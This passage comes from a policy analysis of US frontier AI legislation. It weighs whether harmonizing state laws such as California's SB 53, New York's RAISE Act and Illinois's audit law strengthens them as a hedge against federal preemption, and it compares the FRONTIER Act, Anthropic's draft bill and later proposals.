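The draft bill that Politico published on October 16, 2026, met that condition poorly. Anthropic had been circulating it among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that it would displace the three states' frontier laws while leaving others, such as child safety laws, in place. The draft required outside evaluators to assess companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them.

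To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the government or the evaluators. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

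Anthropic had a reason to want a court involved. In June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to force an Anthropic model off the market with, in Bullock's words, "no due process for the affected company", and a judge could prevent a similar action. But the draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, a restriction the July FRONTIER Act did not contain. The draft gave federal officials no power to tighten the rules either, so any stronger protection would have needed another act of Congress.

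Hashim credits Anthropic's draft with better rules than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of AI that automates AI research. But the draft is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's support for the Massachusetts evaluations, which a federal ceiling like the draft's would probably have blocked. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, later said that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

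### From a ceiling to a floor

On November 19, after Democrats had won control of the next House, Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with what she called "floor preemption". The act would override state laws that are weaker than the federal law and leave more protective ones in place. Trahan has not released the full text. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

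Two other proposals followed within about two weeks. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from the Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and the Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), neither proposal nor the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws.

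All three go beyond the state laws they would leave in place. No state requires approval before release, and none lets officials limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, as the SAFE AI Act would. If Congress passed any of them, states would have less need to write their own frontier rules, though they could still require more frequent evaluations or protect more whistleblowers, for example. Hashim and colleagues' main criticism of the SAFE AI Act is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months, during which state laws would continue to apply.

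A federal floor would give companies a common minimum in every state, but not the single rulebook they asked for. They might have to file with a federal office as well as three state ones. California and New York could reduce the extra work by accepting federal incident reports under their existing clauses.

The test of which law is "more protective" could also cause disputes. Suppose the federal law required one evaluation a year by a licensed evaluator, and a state required three a year but let unlicensed evaluators do them. The state's rule would be stricter about frequency but looser about qualifications. If a court compared the laws as a whole, the federal law might override the state's rule. If it compared them duty by duty, a developer might have to hire a licensed evaluator and still evaluate its models three times a year. Trahan's bill text will need to specify which comparison applies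 and who makes it.

The White House has meanwhile started making its own demands. Hashim and colleagues report that its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. A later president could drop that demand without asking Congress. Any bills that Congress hasn't passed when its session ends in early January will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

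## Does harmonization strengthen or weaken the state hedge?

Congress could end all three state frontier AI laws with a single act, which changes what states gain by copying one another's laws. A state law insures against weak or reversible federal policy only if it survives and requires something worthwhile. Harmonization affects both a law's survival and its requirements, sometimes helping one while hurting the other.

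### Five attempts compared

| Case | Whose text | Duties | Who asked | Power to go further |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy laws | Virginia's, which came from an Amazon lobbyist; later Connecticut's | Down at first, then up in several states | Mostly industry | Kept; Maryland used it |
| Automated decisions | Connecticut's 2024 bill | Up in Colorado, then down before the law took effect | Legislators | Kept, but Colorado retreated |
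| New York's rewrite | California's SB 53 | Mostly down | Governor Hochul, amid industry pressure | Kept; a new office can add reporting duties |
| Illinois | California's and New York's | Up | Legislators, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic | Kept, by passing another law |
| Massachusetts (pending) | All three frontier laws | Up | Senators and Anthropic; OpenAI objects | Would keep it |

"Down" means that New York's version is weaker than the bill its legislature passed in June 2025, and "up" means that the Illinois and Massachusetts versions are stricter than the laws they copied.

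Duties mostly weakened where lobbyists, or a governor under industry pressure, chose the text, and they grew stronger where legislators took another state's frontier law and added to it. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, though, and company support doesn't prove that a law is weak, since OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois audit.

New York's case is more complicated than the table shows. Senator Andrew Gounardes, who sponsored the RAISE Act, told San Francisco Public Press that he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the talks. But Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, reports that Hochul's first draft went further than the trade group Tech:NYC wanted. Her sources said the group, which represents local companies that uniformity was supposed to help, preferred some of the RAISE Act's own wording.

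Whether New York gained or lost also depends on the alternative. The final law is much weaker than the June bill, but Hochul reportedly threatened a veto. A veto would have left California as the only state with a frontier AI law at that point. Signing the governor's version was therefore much better as a hedge than vetoing the bill, although one of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between the two.

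In all five cases, states stayed free to legislate again. A state that copies a law this year can amend it next year, unless Congress or a court prevents it. But copying makes later changes politically harder, because legislators who want to go further have to explain why their state should stop matching the others.

### What the hedge gains

Matching laws remove much of the basis for the complaint about cost, which should make them harder to attack. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, wrote that frontier developers were not yet facing the substantial extra burden that supporters of preemption had predicted. They noted that a leaked draft of President Trump's December 2025 order named SB 53 as a burdensome law, while the published order did not. They thought many companies would now be unlikely to lobby hard against such rules.

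Later events only partly support them. The GW Regulatory Studies Center argues that the order rolled back or narrowed laws in Colorado, Utah and Texas but did not stop the three frontier laws. This comparison is weakened by the fact that Texas had narrowed its main AI bill nine months before the order, and that the frontier laws apply to a few rich companies, some of which supported the laws.

Alignment also hasn't satisfied the critics. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that shared language creates only "the appearance of alignment" when states differ on thresholds, triggers and oversight. New York's final law uses California's thresholds, so the criticism is now mostly about deadlines, filings and the new office. The FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July, would still have displaced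 all three laws. Opponents who object to the duties themselves have no reason to drop their opposition when states adopt the same ones.

The better argument for copying is that a duty repealed in one state can remain law in another. Colorado was the only state to enact the full automated-decision template. When it replaced that law in May 2026, it dropped the main duties and, as EPIC notes, the requirement to report to the attorney general, so the template was no longer law anywhere. If Virginia's governor had signed HB 2094, a weaker version would have remained.

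The frontier laws are a better hedge. If California repealed SB 53, a developer serving New Yorkers would still have to publish a safety framework, and residents of other states could still read it. This overlap makes the New York copy useful as insurance. The same overlap leads Lapowsky to call the copy largely redundant, since developers already have to comply in California, though it does let a second attorney general punish violations.

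Still, states don't make these decisions in isolation. If companies persuaded California's legislators that safety frameworks were useless paperwork, they would use the same evidence in New York and Illinois. Copies of a law in other states protect best against local political problems, such as a hostile governor, and less well against an argument or lobbying campaign that works in all of those states.

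Matching laws may also help small state offices learn from one another. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives officials a framework for analyzing incident reports or summaries of internal use. If New York's office develops a good method, California can apply it to nearly identical documents. The offices could also compare auditors. Bullock fears that audit firms in Illinois will compete to cause the least trouble for the companies that pay them. Officials in three states would be more likely than officials in one to notice a firm that approves everything.

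Bullock's larger objection is that even good cooperation can't give the states anything like federal expertise. He is probably right, particularly about weapons. But the hedge is for periods when federal officials lack the authority or the will to use that expertise, and during those periods three cooperating offices are more useful than three isolated ones.

Supporters of alignment also hope that Congress will adopt a rule the states have already tried. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", where acting early may lock in bad rules but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to help by making companies produce evidence that later policymakers can use.

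Congress has borrowed from later state laws as well as the first. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports. The July bill used a 72-hour deadline and required yearly independent audits, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a Canary Institute blog post. The 72-hour deadline matches New York's, and the audit requirement resembles Illinois's. Federal drafters may have had other reasons for these choices, but they at least had the states' additions to draw on.

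However, this floor has barely been tested. SB 53 had been in force for about five months when the June draft appeared, and the Illinois audits don't begin until 2028. The July bill would have displaced the Illinois requirement before it produced any audit reports. So far, the states have mainly given Congress text that legislators can pass and companies can accept, which is useful but provides little evidence of whether the rules prevent harm.

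The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights expects that either a patchwork of state laws or a de facto national standard would eventually push the federal government toward a strong common law, so uniformity is not the only way to get Congress to act.

### What the hedge can lose

States that copy a law may settle on whatever text was easiest to pass. CSIS describes the most widely accepted safety measures as the "minimum common denominator" that companies, experts and governments could agree on. It also found that many of the same people and companies influenced both the state bills and the European rules. Agreement among these texts is therefore weaker evidence of their quality than if separate groups had written them.

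New York dropped a proposed ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and no state has enacted one, which supports this worry. The history of outside checks is more encouraging. According to CSIS, California's legislators added a mandatory outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. New York dropped its own requirement too. Illinois still went on to require an audit, though an audit is milder than an evaluation of the models.

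Events can also revive ideas that seemed finished. In a comparison that ran through June 2026, CSIS found that the kill switch from California's vetoed 2024 bill had lost support. By September, after the Hugging Face break-in, Newsom had asked experts to reconsider it.

Another reason some scholars expect weak rules is that states compete for business. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Policy Diffusion among the U.S. States* (2024) explains that states copied one another's lotteries partly because they feared losing revenue to their neighbors. The same competition can discourage labor and environmental rules if lawmakers think businesses will leave.

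A developer's threat to leave a state has less force against frontier laws. A developer that moves its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin still has to follow California's law if it serves Californians. But states compete for AI offices and data centers, and governors may worry about seeming unfriendly to the industry. Matching an existing law reduces that worry, but as more states do so, a state that goes further stands out more.

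#### Copying and experiments

In 1932 Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that a courageous state may "serve as a laboratory" for the country. If every state copies SB 53, the country tests only that approach. But many scholars doubt that states experiment enough even when they are free to. Wiseman and Owen cite fear of failure and free riding, in which states wait for others to experiment and then copy the results. In their case studies, federal agencies designed and largely ran the rigorous experiments.

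In *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, Callander and Harstad (2013) use a mathematical model to show how the prospect of a national rule can change this. Two states each choose a policy and decide whether to experiment with it. An experiment costs *k* and succeeds with probability *p*, and success makes the policy worth 1 more. A state on its own should therefore experiment whenever *p* is greater than *k*.

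Now suppose a neighbor with the same preferences and policy is already experimenting. The state can copy the neighbor's success, so its own experiment helps only if it succeeds and the neighbor's fails. The expected benefit falls to *p*(1 − *p*). With even odds, it falls from one half to one quarter, and a state whose cost of experimenting is between those amounts will wait.

In Callander and Harstad's model, each of two states chooses a policy the other won't want to copy. This forces the other state to do its own experiments, but it makes the results less useful to both. If a central government will later impose one state's policy on both, each state has a reason to compete to have its policy chosen. The states may then experiment more and choose policies closer to what the other would accept. Callander and Harstad call this a policy tournament. Once the experiments are over, though, imposing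 one policy does harm in the model, because a state may have to accept a rule it likes less.

Frontier legislation looks somewhat like this tournament. Legislators have written laws that other states and Congress could adopt, and companies have promoted their preferred versions. In the model, however, everyone sees the results before the government chooses. A Congress that imposed a ceiling in 2026 would have chosen before most of the results were known. This is an argument for delaying a national ceiling, and it doesn't require states to keep their laws different forever.

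Success is also harder to observe in practice than in the model. A year without an AI catastrophe doesn't prove that safety frameworks work. Because a frontier developer usually applies one safety program everywhere, researchers can't compare regulated companies in Massachusetts with unregulated ones in Ohio. Even an experiment with independent evaluations in Massachusetts would therefore be less informative than the word "laboratory" implies.

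#### Shared mistakes

Experience in financial regulation suggests that common rules can create risks. Romano (2019), in *Pitfalls of Global Harmonization of Systemic Risk Regulation*, argues that international banking rules encouraged banks to follow similar strategies before the 2008 crisis. When those strategies failed, the damage spread worldwide.

The frontier laws leave more room for variety because each developer chooses its own safety methods, so three matching statutes need not give companies the same weakness. But the statutes share the same limits on what companies must report. California said the Hugging Face break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, and New York and Illinois had copied that law's narrow list of incidents. Once the New York and Illinois laws are in force, a similar event might not have to be reported under any of the three.

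The computing threshold that determines whom the state laws cover is another shared bet. CSIS traces it to President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump later revoked. When Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill, he warned that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as the largest ones. The European Union's AI Office can place a smaller model under its strictest rules. An early version of SB 53 would have had the attorney general report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous, but lawmakers removed that provision. If a smaller model turned out to be a serious threat, it could fall outside all three state laws.

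Harmonized state laws could also fall to the same legal challenge, for example if the Supreme Court held that a state can't make developers publish risk assessments. Different wording would give some states a better chance of keeping their laws.

In an earlier article on banking rules, *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions*, Romano proposed letting countries depart from the common standard after a review by their peers. Regulators would then monitor each departure and stop any that increased the risk to the wider system. In a looser version, states could keep a shared core and invite one state at a time to try a different list of incidents or a lower computing threshold, with the others agreeing to study the results.

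#### From floor to ceiling

Matching laws also make preemption easier. Congress can replace three similar state laws with their common text and make it a ceiling, and companies that already follow that text have little to lose. When the June draft appeared, Carson, a critic quoted by ArcaMax, said it would turn the existing floor for state AI laws into a federal ceiling. Lapowsky's source had made the same complaint about New York's rewrite six months earlier.

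The July bill also risked leaving companies with neither state nor federal rules. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that nothing tied the preemption to the new federal duties, so the state rules could have remained displaced even if a court had struck down the federal transparency rules.

But Congress doesn't need a state template to preempt state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have displaced many kinds of state law and put almost nothing in their place. A ready template at least gave later sponsors something to offer in return for preemption. The proposals of November and December 2026 also show that Congress can build on state text and still let states require more. Harmonization makes it easier to write a federal ceiling on state requirements, but members of Congress would still have to choose to impose one.

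### An illustrative calculation

Suppose California, New York and Illinois all impose the same duty, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of losing it over the next few years. These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. The losses might come from repeal, a hostile governor or a lawsuit that turns on something peculiar to one state. The chance that all three disappear is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 percent.

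Now add a 25 percent chance that Congress ends all three at once. The duty disappears everywhere if Congress acts, or if Congress doesn't act and all three states lose it anyway:

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.027) = 0.270, or about 27 percent.

| Number of states with the duty | Chance of losing every copy, local risks only | With a 25% federal risk added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 9% | 31.8% |
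| 3 | 2.7% | 27.0% |
| 10 | Less than 0.001% | 25.0% |

Adding a second copy reduces the total risk a great deal, but going from three copies to ten reduces it by only two percentage points, because the 25 percent federal risk remains however many copies there are. Halving the federal risk to 12.5 percent would help far more, lowering the total risk with three copies to about 15 percent.

The result therefore depends heavily on how alignment affects Congress. If matching laws calm the industry and make preemption less likely, they strengthen the hedge by lowering the federal risk as well as by adding states. If they instead give Congress a template and raise the federal risk to 40 percent, the total risk with three states rises to about 42 percent, which is not much better than the 47.5 percent for one state at the original federal risk.

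Car emissions rules are a real example. Federal law bars states from setting their own vehicle emissions standards, but California can get a waiver from the Environmental Protection Agency, and other states may then copy its rules. The Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* reports that 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of the standards by 2025. California estimated that, together with these states, it accounted for more than 40 percent of new light-duty vehicle registrations.

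Congress voted to cancel three of the waivers in May 2025, and Trump signed the measures in June. The states that copied California's rules relied on the same federal permission, so their rules gave California no backup. A year later, the EPA sent Congress another four waivers for possible cancellation, including one from 2009 (Aber, Freedhoff and colleagues, 2026, *EPA Sends 4 More California Vehicle Emission Waivers to Congress*).

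Copying did give California allies. Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025) reports that ten states with identical versions of the canceled rules joined California's lawsuit the day Trump signed. The suit was still pending in June 2026. A shared loss can also be temporary, since the first Trump administration withdrew one waiver and the Biden administration restored it in 2022.

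State AI laws are less exposed to federal override than the car rules because states don't need federal permission to pass them. Congress canceled the waivers for the car rules through a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while an ordinary preemption bill usually needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But if such a bill passed, it would override the same law in ten states as easily as in one.

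The hedge's value also depends on how much protection the surviving law gives. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shared duty gives 10 units of protection and a stricter duty gives 30. With three copies of the shared duty, the chance that at least one survives is 73 percent, so the expected protection is 7.3 units. A single stricter law has a 52.5 percent chance of surviving, but its expected protection is 15.8 units.

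Nobody can measure AI safety in such units, and a strict law that a governor would veto provides no protection. But the calculation shows why counting states is a poor way to judge the hedge. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which satisfies SB 53 with a framework written in cursory and general terms. If twenty states accepted the same document, the framework requirement would be very hard to abolish but would still provide little protection.

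A mixture may work better than either extreme. Several states could keep a common core of requirements while one or two require more. If Massachusetts required independent evaluations and later repealed that requirement, the framework and incident-reporting requirements would survive in the other states. If Congress set a floor, the stricter state could keep its additional requirements.

### Common formats and common strictness

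States can standardize their paperwork and still require different levels of safety. They could agree on one incident form, one website for filing it, one way to calculate computing power and revenue, and one set of credentials for auditors. This would save companies money with almost no loss to the public.

Reporting deadlines, outside testing, fines and bans on releasing dangerous models determine how strict a law is. Making these rules the same across states can reduce protection while saving companies little of the cost of following differing laws. New York's rewrite adopted shared definitions, which spared companies a second legal analysis. It also matched strictness by dropping the deployment ban and lowering fines, which mostly reduced regulation.

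Definitions need care because they can look like formatting but affect how much a law requires. "Large frontier developer" determines which companies need a framework, and "critical safety incident" determines which events developers must report to the state. States could use the same terms but set their own thresholds. For example, a shared form could list stolen model weights, loss of control and deception as separate categories, and each state could choose which ones companies must report and whether to require a report only when someone has been hurt. Developers would then need only one system for recording incidents.

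The federal-equivalence clauses already separate the two to some extent. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three states let qualifying federal standards satisfy certain state duties. A company can use the federal process only if the state decides it is strict enough. States could accept one another's audits and evaluators on the same terms.

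The approach would help even more with hiring software, where small vendors face rules that differ in form as well as strictness. DLA Piper (2026) notes that Colorado gives people a right to human review after an adverse decision but doesn't let them opt out of automated decisions. California lets them opt out unless the business offers an appeal to a human reviewer. If the two states agreed on what counts as a proper human review, an employer could use one review process in both, and each state could still decide when applicants are entitled to it.

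A common format would also make it easier for a state to require more. A legislature that wanted to know about stolen model weights could add a line to a form companies already use, and opponents would find it harder to call that another set of rules.
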